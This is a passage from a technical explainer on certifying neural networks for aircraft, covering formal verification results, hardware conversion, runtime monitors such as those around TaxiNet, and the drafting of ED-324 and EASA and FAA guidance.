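The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines a refined version of the bounds calculated above with splitting the problem into cases, and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94 percent. The time limit for each ACAS Xu property was 116 seconds, whereas Reluplex had needed an average of almost three hours per network for its slowest set of proofs. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved. Two people built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, so better tools may now arrive quickly.

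The 94 percent applies to problems chosen for a competition. In a separate trial, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks on image classifiers and failed to finish 5 percent of them. Developers had trained these classifiers specifically to make proofs easier, which can greatly reduce accuracy. One network classified 57 percent of the original images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35 percent of the images that the answer would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

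Regulators would also need a reason to trust the solver. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Katz and colleagues had already warned that, because of rounding errors, Reluplex's results were not guaranteed. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that engineers would not have to trust the solver itself.

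### No formula for a runway

An engineer can write conditions for ACAS Xu such as "distance greater than this, speed less than that", but a single pixel in a camera image means nothing on its own. To prove that the runway alert never misses a truck, someone would first need a formula over a million brightness values that defines which images show a runway with a truck on it. A rule such as "a dark block on a paler strip" would include shadows and exclude white trucks. An engineer who had the right formula could program it directly and would not need a neural network.

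Faster computers and better solvers cannot remove this limit, because the statement to prove is missing. Researchers usually instead prove robustness around one labelled photograph at a time. In one set of competition problems, each pixel may change by 1 of 255 brightness levels. Another set covers camera movement, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Ordinary changes in an image are much larger than one brightness level. Suppose a white runway marking has a brightness of 0.9 and the tarmac beside it 0.3. If the image shifts by one pixel, pixels along the marking's edge change by 0.6, or 153 levels. A proof for changes of one level does not cover this shift.

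The taxiing network in the table shows one way around the problem. Its developers connected it to a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. They can then state a property in terms of position and heading instead of pixels. But the proof only covers images that the second network can produce. The developer still needs data to show that these images represent what a real camera will capture.

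Cofer therefore proposed starting with networks that have a few well-defined sensor inputs, "i.e., not images". He thought they could be approved even at Level A, with a full learning assurance process and unintended behaviour ruled out by formal proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. This supports the engineers who think simple networks can be approved before the problem of vision is solved. Collins and EASA moved towards this in 2023 with a joint project on the network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts. Among other things, they checked that its estimates rose or fell as they should when readings changed, and the project put forward formal methods as a possible means of compliance for some of EASA's objectives.

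### From the training computer to the aircraft

A proof or test result applies to one version of a network, and converting that version to run on the aircraft's computer may change it. The aircraft's processor may store numbers with fewer digits, add them in a different order or approximate some functions.

Even a single instruction can change a result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after multiplying, 5.6088 becomes 5.61 and the result is 0.01. Some processors have a "fused multiply-add" instruction, which rounds only at the end and gives 0.0088. A network repeats such operations thousands or millions of times, and a small difference in a score can change its decision, as with ACAS Xu.

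Image networks often need special chips as well. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes work on one that stores inputs and weights as 8-bit integers, which allow only 256 values. The usual compiler for this chip transforms the network in so many ways that engineers struggle to trace the result back to the original. The team wrote a simpler compiler that saves the result of each step for inspection, and demonstrated it in simulation on a small network that reads handwritten digits.

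Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have worked through the conversion problem for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Helicopters have no weight sensor, so crews add up the empty weight, people, fuel and cargo, and use a cautious figure. The network infers the weight from flight data during takeoff. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and show more accurately when parts need replacing.

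Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, used an early version of this network to define what a faithful conversion is. The converted network does not have to give identical answers, but it must still meet every accuracy requirement that the trained network met. For a single estimate,

error of converted network ≤ error of trained network + difference between the two.

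The trained network had an average error of 0.053, and the requirement allowed 0.07, so the conversion could change each answer by up to 0.017. Other measures of accuracy allowed smaller changes, and the strictest allowed only 0.008. Programmers can check that the conversion stays within this limit by comparing the outputs of the original and converted networks, without knowing the helicopter's true weight.

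With 32-bit numbers on an aircraft processor, the outputs differed by less than a millionth. In tests on an ordinary computer, 16-bit and 14-bit integers also passed, but 12-bit integers failed because they changed some answers by 0.02. These are the largest differences the team found in 4,288 test samples, and they leave a proof for all inputs to future work.

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, set a stricter standard for a newer version, which they assumed would need Level C. They required its output on the aircraft processor to match the trained network's in every bit. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight matched on all the test data. The ninth matched once they told the compiler to avoid fused multiply-add instructions. The team could then apply the accuracy results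 from the training computer to the aircraft computer.

The team also used a formal proof to show that the network's calculations stay within the processor's number format, though the proof does not show that the estimates are right. The network reads 14 flight parameters at 25 moments and carries some of its results forward from one moment to the next. In the original design, these results could grow without limit and overflow the format. The team changed the design to keep them between 0 and 1, then used interval bound propagation to prove that every intermediate value fits. Engineers can define this property exactly, whatever the network is for.

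The proof also allows for retraining. The team stores the weights as a parameter data item, an approach that Dmitriev and colleagues had rejected, but limits their size so that no permitted set of weights can make the code overflow. After retraining, the team only has to check that the new weights are within these limits to rule out overflow, though it would have to test accuracy again.

The evidence for accuracy remains statistical. On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9 percent of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight, within the 3 percent requirement. But individual errors can be much larger. In the 2025 tests of the earlier version, the largest error was ten times the average, and a perfect conversion would reproduce it.

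## Monitors, backups and safety arguments

A developer can accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and try to catch its errors in flight. A runtime monitor, usually conventional software, checks the network continuously and switches to a simpler backup when something looks unsafe. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance.

Aviation has used runtime assurance for years. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) gives the example of a system on some military aircraft that warns pilots who are about to hit the ground and takes over if they do not react. GPS receivers can also compare redundant satellite signals to detect a faulty one. The floating limiter on NASA's F-15 did a similar job for a neural network in 2006.

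### The four parts

Brat and Pai divide runtime assurance into four functions. For a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, they would work like this:

1. **Input assurance** checks the data that the monitor and the backup rely on, such as the aircraft's position.
2. **The monitor** looks for signs that the network is about to steer the aircraft off the taxiway.
3. **The switch** disconnects the network and connects the backup. It must not flick back and forth between them, because that could make the aircraft unstable.
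4. **The backup** keeps the aircraft safe. It can do much less than the network, and on a taxiway it may only need to brake.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four things a monitor can watch. The monitor can check whether the network's inputs are of a kind it handles badly, whether its internal activity is unusual, or whether its outputs exceed set limits. It can also watch the aircraft instead of the network, for example by checking the aircraft's distance from the edge of the taxiway.

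Brat and Pai want the monitor and backup to be simpler than the network, so that engineers can assure them by conventional means. Conditions that make the network fail must not disable either of them. The developer must also assure them at least as rigorously as the network, and to a level that matches the worst outcome they are meant to prevent.

Engineers disagree about how much of a network's assurance work a monitor can replace. According to Brat and Pai, ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), an industry standard for runtime assurance, supports using this approach with functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance. Cofer describes an attractive goal behind the standard's 2017 edition, which was to let a drone developer improve a complex function without having the whole aircraft approved again. Brat and Pai still want full assurance of the network, because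 a monitor may not catch every hazardous interaction between parts of the system.

EASA is also cautious. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that the agency does not lower a learned component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system, although the agency is exploring monitors as a means of compliance. A monitor could therefore make an aircraft safer without reducing the developer's work on the network.

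### What a monitor gains

The basic calculation is

rate of undetected errors = network's error rate × chance that the monitor misses an error that has occurred.

Suppose the steering network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such error in 100. The rate of undetected errors is then

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour,

which just meets the ceiling for a major failure condition.

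Dividing the problem this way also reduces the testing. Developers would need 3,000 failure-free hours to confirm the network's own failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour, instead of 300,000 to confirm 10⁻⁵ directly. To confirm that the monitor misses no more than one error in 100, they could insert 300 errors and check that the monitor catches them all.

This leaves out the backup, which can fail too. A fuller version is

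rate of unsafe events = undetected errors + (detected errors + false alarms) × chance that the backup fails.

If the monitor raises a false alarm every 100 hours and the backup fails one time in 1,000, false alarms alone cause unsafe events at a rate of 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same rate as undetected errors. Brat and Pai think a more critical function may justify more false alarms, but the system can tolerate them only if the backup is very reliable.

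### When glare defeats both

What matters in the first formula is how often the monitor misses an error when the network has already failed. Suppose the monitor also uses a camera. It misses half of all errors in glare and one in 100 otherwise, and glare is present 1 percent of the time. The result depends on how many of the network's errors happen in glare:

| Share of network errors that occur in glare | Errors the monitor misses | Undetected errors per hour |
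|---|---|---|
| 1% (glare does not affect the network) | 1.5% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 5.9% | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 25.5% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100% | 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The network's overall error rate is the same in every row. If half of its errors occur in glare, the system has 26 times as many undetected errors as originally calculated. Inserting errors at random moments would not reveal this, because only 1 percent of the test errors would coincide with glare. The engineers would measure a miss rate of about 1.5 percent instead of the true 25.5 percent.

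Improving the monitor in clear conditions hardly helps either. Even if it caught every error when there was no glare, the rate in the third row would only fall from 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The developer needs a monitor that works in glare, probably one that uses a different kind of sensor.

### The TaxiNet demonstrations

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway or taxiway. A controller uses the estimate to steer. Collins Aerospace and its partners put several monitors around the network in a project partly funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), the conference paper about the demonstration, starts from the view that such a system cannot be certified with current methods.

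Cofer describes four monitors:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the speeds measured by GPS to track the aircraft's distance from the centre line | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |
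| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To let the aircraft resume after an intervention |

The inertial monitor does not depend on light or satellites, but its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute, which is most of the way from the centre line to the edge of a runway 45 metres wide. The system therefore starts the inertial monitor from the best recent position and uses it only as a last resort.

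The system can command the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. It bases this on both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance sharply. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 2 m/s², an aircraft needs 35 metres to stop from 10 m/s but only about 11 metres from 5 m/s. Slowing down may also give the network time to recover, so that the aircraft doesn't stop on a runway unnecessarily.

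To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained some networks badly. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These two tests show that the mechanism works, but they are far too few to measure how often it would miss an error.

A monitor can be less accurate than the function it checks, so GPS can be good enough to check the network without being good enough to steer by. An error of two or three metres would make for poor steering along a centre line, but it may be acceptable for detecting that the aircraft is about to leave the runway.

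Cofer later described a similar arrangement for avoiding other aircraft. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path, and its own aircraft's path under both the network's plan and a conventional backup's plan. It checks whether each plan keeps the aircraft far enough apart and selects one. The team again included a deliberately faulty network. Boeing has also demonstrated automated taxiing and runway safety systems on a Cessna Caravan in a project with EASA, as Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*.

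### Storing every wrong answer

A monitor normally has to recognise errors as they happen. If developers can find all the errors in advance, they can store the right answers instead. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems based on early prototypes from the ACAS X family. One commands turns and the other commands climbs and descents.

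The method starts with a complete table of correct commands. The team trains networks to reproduce it, then compares their outputs with the table at every point. Wherever a network is wrong, the team stores the correct command in a second, smaller table called a safety net. In flight, the system checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
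|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system gives the right command at every point in the table, however poor the networks are, although a worse network needs more corrections. The team argues that this satisfies EASA's request for a limit on generalisation error, because the error is zero.

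That guarantee applies only to the points in the table. Real situations usually fall between them, so the system rounds each one to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate. An earlier safety net by other researchers used formal verification to cover the regions between the points, but only for a reduced version of the problem.

The comparison with ACAS X also overstates the memory saved. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals of 4.76 and 222.83 MiB with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, but their systems cover a much smaller problem. For example, the one that commands turns assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. One byte is enough to record the right command at each point, so a plain list of all the commands would give the same answers as the safety nets in less memory, about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and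 descents.

The team expects a more compact format to reduce the larger safety net to about 20 MiB. Compression would matter more at full scale, where one network's part of the table could have about 1.2 billion points. The team says a full-scale safety net would be considerably larger than theirs but does not estimate its size.

Safety nets therefore suit a function that has a finite table of right answers that is too big for the aircraft's computer, but the runway alert has no such table.

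### Overarching Properties

Monitors and safety nets do not fit neatly into a standard that lists activities for developing software. The FAA and NASA are considering a different basis for approval, called the Overarching Properties. Instead of completing a fixed list of activities, the developer argues that the product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want from the product.
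- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

For the runway alert, requirements that include trucks but omit snowploughs would violate intent. If the network missed a truck that the requirements cover, it would violate correctness. If the network had also learned to sound the alert at a certain pattern of shadows, the developer would have to show that this was harmless. The software in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed its specification, so it arguably satisfied correctness but not intent.

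Each argument starts with a claim, such as "this network has the property of correctness". The claim rests on premises that must all be true, and the developer supplies evidence for each one. The developer can choose the evidence, so a proof might support one premise and flight tests another. This approach suits neural networks better than requiring structural coverage.

However, a safety argument makes it less clear when the developer has done enough. A company can plan and budget for the fixed list of objectives in DO-178C, but a regulator has to judge whether an argument's premises and evidence are convincing, and two regulators may disagree. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence a learned component needs, from its requirements to its installation in the aircraft, but does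 not specify how much is enough for a given level of criticality.

### GE's Level A study

In July 2026 the FAA published a study in which GE applied the Overarching Properties to a hypothetical Level A function. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an aircraft pointed along the runway centre line after touchdown. The study covers one version that a pilot could override and one without a pilot. The team had previously tried its approach on a Level D function and wanted a harder test. The study does not represent FAA policy.

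The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own frozen network, which estimates the aircraft's distance and angle relative to the centre line. An input filter in front of each network is supposed to block images unlike those in the training data. The flight management computer combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues traced the possible failures from the aircraft down to the networks. Noise or a tilted image might cause a network to make an error, or the filter might block an unfamiliar image and leave the system without an answer. A network can also give a wrong answer for an image that looks normal. Such errors are expected of neural networks, but Paul and colleagues count them as failures whenever they could endanger the aircraft.

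Innocuity was the hardest property to argue, because nobody can identify which parts of a network serve no requirement. They instead propose identifying every way the network could cause harm and writing a requirement to cover each one, either for the network or for the equipment that receives its output. They acknowledge in a footnote that proving such a list complete is hard.

The network cannot detect its own wrong answer to a normal image, so the flight management computer has to. The computer must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. The danger depends on how long those ten cycles last. An aircraft travelling at 60 m/s and pointing three degrees off the centre line drifts sideways by about 3 metres in one second. In ten seconds, it would drift about 31 metres and leave a runway 45 metres wide.

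The requirement also does not cover cases where the cameras give the same wrong answer. Three cameras are a good defence against one dirty lens, but snow on the centre line or a gap in the training data could mislead all three networks in the same way, and the computer would detect no disagreement. Paul and colleagues do not discuss such shared errors, although they may well be the main risk at Level A.

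The argument depends on several assumptions about the rest of the aircraft. The cameras must process images in flight exactly as they did during training and testing. Other engineers have to verify that processing separately and check that the flight management computer meets its new requirement. The conventional parts can go through DO-178C and the other existing standards.

The study used an existing network and public data, which fall well short of Level A. The images all showed one runway in a flight simulator, seen from a camera on the right wing. The network's input was only 8 × 16 pixels. Its error score at night was four to six times as high as in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. The score combines errors in distance and angle, so it does not show how far the aircraft would stray from the centre line.

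The study therefore sets out what a developer would have to prove but does not prove it for this system. The questions it leaves open include how to define an abnormal image for the input filter, how to quantify a network's chance of failure, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect a network's failures in flight. A regulator would need answers to all of these before accepting a Level A system of this kind.

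### When there is no simple check

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which the FAA published in June 2026, also treats monitoring as unfinished. The project behind it ran from 2021 to 2024 and assessed runtime assurance and contingency management (planning what the aircraft does when something goes wrong). The report calls for better ways to manage the uncertainty in learned models, new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring.

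A more basic objection is that perception tasks may have no simple monitor. A monitor can check a steering command against the edge of a taxiway, but to check the answer "runway clear", it would have to find out whether a truck is on the runway, which is the problem the developer used a neural network to solve. Cofer asks whether the monitor and backup can be easier to verify than the network. After its machine learning project, AVSI similarly asked when this type of architecture cannot work.

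One reply is to check the conditions instead of the network's answer. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring whether the aircraft is still inside the network's operational design domain. For the runway alert, simple software could check the visibility and the position of the sun. In the earlier example of an airport with fog 30 percent of the time, switching the network off in fog would reduce its miss rate while in use from 6.7 to 1 percent, but pilots would have no alert during the fog, and the monitor would not reduce the remaining 1 percent miss rate.

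A monitor could instead use another sensor, as the TaxiNet monitors did. Radar might detect a truck that glare hides from the camera, and some airport vehicles transmit their position. Neither will detect every obstacle, but even a partial check reduces undetected errors if it works when the camera fails. A second neural network could also act as the monitor, as in the runway sign classifier, but it is no simpler than the first.

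Some functions are easier to back up than others. If the alert only advises the pilots, the system can switch it off and tell them, and they can keep looking out of the window. An aircraft on approach can usually break off the landing, which does not require identifying the obstacle. GE's function is harder to back up because it operates after touchdown, when taking off again may no longer be possible. Without a pilot, the backup would have to keep the aircraft on the runway by some other means, and braking alone does not correct its direction.

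## The unfinished standard and the two regulators

Tests, proofs and monitors can each supply part of the evidence for a neural network. A standard would specify which parts a company needs at a given assurance level, so that the company does not have to negotiate them from scratch. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing such a standard together, which is why it has two numbers, ED-324/ARP6983.

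EASA and the FAA are both helping to draft the new standard and accept that the existing standards need an addition. They differ over what the addition should require, and neither has finished its own guidance.

### Seven years of drafting

The joint committee was formed in 2019 and includes companies, regulators and universities. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half, lists its first task as a report on the gaps in existing standards, due within six months. The committee published that report, the Statement of Concerns, in April 2021, at least 16 months after it started. It did not have an agreed set of terms until December 2024.

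SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025, reports that SAE's first ballot on the standard closed on 7 April and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee finished Draft 7 at a meeting in Brussels, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from anyone who registered, for 45 days from 1 August. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026, and the committee aimed to publish the standard in June.

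That target has since slipped to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's page. The page still lists ED-324 as a draft and says the working group will next meet on 7 December. It does not mention the second ballot or its result, but if the draft had passed without problems in March, the committee would probably not have needed the extra six months.

| Document | Target given in August 2025 | Later target on EUROCAE's page |
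|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | June 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Report on human factors | None | 31 December 2026 |
| Report on information security | None | 31 December 2026 |
| Worked use cases | Second quarter of 2026 | 30 June 2027 |
| Supporting information | None | 30 June 2027 |
| Report on reinforcement learning | None | 30 June 2027 |

The new dates look approximate. EUROCAE's page also gives 31 December 2024 for the set of terms, which came out on 12 December, and 31 December 2020 for the Statement of Concerns, which came out four months later. The target for the standard may mean little more than "this year". The use cases have been delayed by a year, so the first companies to apply the standard will probably not have its worked examples.

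The title has changed as well. StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists the document under an earlier number, AS6983, as a "process standard" for products implementing AI. EUROCAE now calls it "considerations" for systems implemented with machine learning. SAE has changed the prefix from AS (aerospace standard) to ARP (aerospace recommended practice). The softer wording need not make the document weaker, because the full title of DO-178C also begins with "Software Considerations", and almost everyone in the industry treats that document as mandatory.

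### What the first issue leaves out

The first issue of the standard covers frozen networks trained by supervised learning, for functions up to Level C. It applies to aircraft with or without a pilot on board, and to ground equipment for air traffic control. Developers still begin with a functional hazard assessment, and if that leads to Level A or B, they cannot use the standard. The runway alert would therefore qualify as a Level C warning, but not as the only check before a landing in fog. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which works by consensus, has not yet agreed on guidance for the two highest levels.

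The first issue of the standard excludes adaptive networks and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, as Boeing's collision-avoidance network did. The committee plans to add reinforcement learning in a second issue, but the report it expects to finish in June 2027 is only an analysis of what the first issue lacks for that purpose.

The standard also doesn't cover human factors or information security. A company that followed it perfectly would still need another way to show that pilots will understand the runway alert and that nobody can tamper with the training images. The committee has set up subgroups on both subjects, but their first reports will describe the concerns without telling developers how to resolve them.

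### A new layer between system and software

The draft leaves ARP4754B, DO-178C and DO-254 unchanged and adds a layer between the system and its individual software and hardware items. Each unit in this layer, called an ML constituent, consists of one or more learned models and their data processing. For the runway alert, this might include the code that crops the camera image, the network, and the step that compares the network's score with the threshold. The developer takes the constituent through a version of the W-shaped process, then hands it to programmers and hardware engineers who follow the existing standards.

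The extra layer is useful because a constituent can span several items. For example, most of the network might run on a custom chip and the last few steps on an ordinary processor. The chip can pass its tests under DO-254 and the processor's software can pass under DO-178C, but neither set of tests shows that the two together still produce the same outputs as the trained network. Someone has to check that on the assembled constituent.

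As in DO-178C, the objectives depend on the assurance level. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a deployed model is software, and it is either correct or incorrect. Their presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, so a network that occasionally misses a truck can apparently still be "correct" if it makes no more errors than its requirements allow.

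The standard is therefore unlikely to specify how many missed trucks are acceptable. A developer would derive that number from the safety assessment, as Pai did for no-entry signs, and the regulator would have to agree to it.

### EASA writes the rules first

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and a second in May 2023. The roadmaps move from exploration to consolidation, and then to a final phase called "pushing barriers". The consolidation phase runs from 2024 to 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

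During the exploration phase, EASA wrote concept papers to tell applicants what it expects while no standard exists. The first appeared in 2021 and Issue 2 in March 2024. The papers are not binding, but EASA wrote in its second roadmap that it was already applying them to certification projects through special conditions.

The papers sort applications by how people and the system share the work. These AI levels have nothing to do with assurance levels. EASA (2026) summarised them for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September:

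| AI level | What the system does | Example with the runway alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | The system warns the pilots, who decide what to do |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | The system breaks off the landing, but the pilots can override it |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | The system breaks off the landing of an aircraft without a pilot |

Level 0 covers systems that only gather or analyse information and have no direct link to a user or a decision.

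Issue 2 covers Levels 1 and 2 and contains numbered objectives. One requires developers to provide quantifiable limits on generalisation error. Developers of large networks have to meet it mostly by testing, because the theoretical limits that MLEAP calculated for such networks were useless. Other objectives require developers to keep records that connect each version of a model to its data and training run, and to show that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer has not degraded it. If the developer later changes that computer, an analysis must identify which objectives need new evidence.

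EASA also asks for two kinds of explanation, one that gives engineers enough insight to find and fix the model's errors and one that gives pilots enough information to know when to rely on it. For the runway alert, a box drawn around the suspected truck might help both groups. If a developer cannot explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures to cover the remaining risk.

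For now, the agency accepts only models trained offline by supervised learning, and it accepts no learned components at assurance Level A or B. These limits nearly match the scope of ED-324.

### From concept papers to regulations

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The proposal contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and applies to AI Levels 1 and 2. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal allows for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, and that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

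The second proposal has to fit the general specifications to each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 regulations and sets of rules that the agency intends to amend. The list covers air traffic control, pilot licensing, drones, airports and ground handling as well as airworthiness.

The public comment period on the first proposal closed in March 2026. Six months later, EASA had yet to publish its responses, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the second proposal as still to come.

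EASA has proposed guidance on aircraft without pilots before settling the rules for systems that only advise a pilot. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules or stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which can operate with no person present. It is the last concept paper in the current roadmap.

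ED-324 matters to this timetable because EASA would like to use it as a means of compliance with the new rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern is whether the document will be ready in time. To be recognised by the agency, the standard must also continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic control, deal with the learned model from beginning to end, and reflect practice in a wide range of companies and projects.

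Even then, ED-324 would support only part of the European proposal. It has no guidance on human factors, one of the three subjects of NPA 2025-07, and it focuses on development assurance, which does not cover ethics.

### Does the AI Act set a deadline?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including ones whose failure could endanger people. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission has to take them into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards such rules.

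In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the Act. The requirements for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The regulation does not explicitly extend this delay to aviation. The articles that amend other laws, including Article 108, have applied since 27 July 2026, six days earlier than planned.

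The amendment also adds the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, a change the legislators describe as a technical correction. It sets no deadline for the Commission to adopt aviation rules, but it requires new rules for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028.

The legal timetable for aviation has therefore hardly changed. Political pressure may have eased, since the requirements that EASA is adapting will not apply to most other products until 2028. But EASA never had a fixed legal deadline for its AI rules, so the postponement cannot explain why they are unfinished.

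### The FAA starts with individual projects

American companies also wanted a plan. *Roadmap to AI/ML in Aviation at the FAA* (Pham, 2023) quotes an advisory committee that had asked in spring 2022 for a published roadmap with phases. The FAA met with industry in 2023 and 2024 and signed its roadmap in July 2024.

The FAA argues there that a single guideline for all AI applications "might not be feasible, usable, or appropriate", because the applications differ so much and nobody has enough experience. It prefers to build up guidance from real projects:

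1. A company proposes a neural network for a modest function and talks to the FAA early.
2. The two agree on the evidence in an issue paper for that project.
3. After several similar projects, the FAA generalises the results into a position paper for that use of AI.
4. Once the policy is stable and other regulators agree, the FAA publishes an advisory circular that any company can follow.

The roadmap names three uses of neural networks to study: replacing an equation that would take too long to solve in flight, recognising features in an image for monitoring, and interpreting the aircraft's surroundings. The problems increase in roughly that order because an equation, unlike a camera image, provides a right answer for every input.

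The FAA planned to draft two policy documents by the end of 2024 and publish its first position papers in early 2026, but gave no date for an advisory circular. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject on 28 September 2026, so the AI documents may have been already final or not yet ready for comment.

In 2024, the agency thought that harmonised methods for functions where a failure could be very serious "might be possible in three to five years", between 2027 and 2029, if government and industry did focused research. The early end of that range looks optimistic because the standard for Level C is still a draft.

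### Tools and teammates

The regulators also differ over what an AI rule should cover. EASA includes ethics and societal acceptance in its framework. The FAA regards societal questions as outside its authority and considers bias only where it affects safety. It gives the example of a pilot health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than for others. Both regulators would object to that system, but the FAA would treat the problem as a failure to perform the intended function for some pilots.

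The two regulators even disagree over terminology. EASA's guidance describes "human-AI teaming" and calls the whole subject "AI trustworthiness". The FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI, and one of its seven principles is to avoid personifying AI. The FAA's roadmap states that AI "cannot be a copilot" and cannot take part in crew resource management, the method pilots use to share work and check each other.

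Calling a pilot and an automatic system a "team" is partly a matter of taste, but it makes it less clear who is responsible for noticing that the runway alert has missed a truck. The FAA wants the designer to state which tasks belong to the pilot and which to the equipment, and to take responsibility for the equipment's tasks. EASA is concerned that people may rely on a system too much or too little, and it also asks for clear responsibilities. The two positions are compatible, but a company will have to describe the same display in different terms to each agency.

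### What the FAA wants to know about the finished model

The most important disagreement concerns evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks ED-324 focuses too much on how a company develops a model and too little on the model installed in the aircraft. In meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and show that the installed system meets them.

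| Characteristic | What it describes | Question for the runway alert |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the right answers in the developer's data | How often does it agree with the labels? |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | What does it do in daylight, and what does it do at night if the company sought approval only for daylight? |
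| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions in use | How many trucks will it miss at airports it has never seen? |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the model's output is | How sure can we be that it misses fewer than one truck in 100? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Does the score jump if the picture becomes a little brighter? |
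| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Do the images include every kind of light and weather in the domain? |

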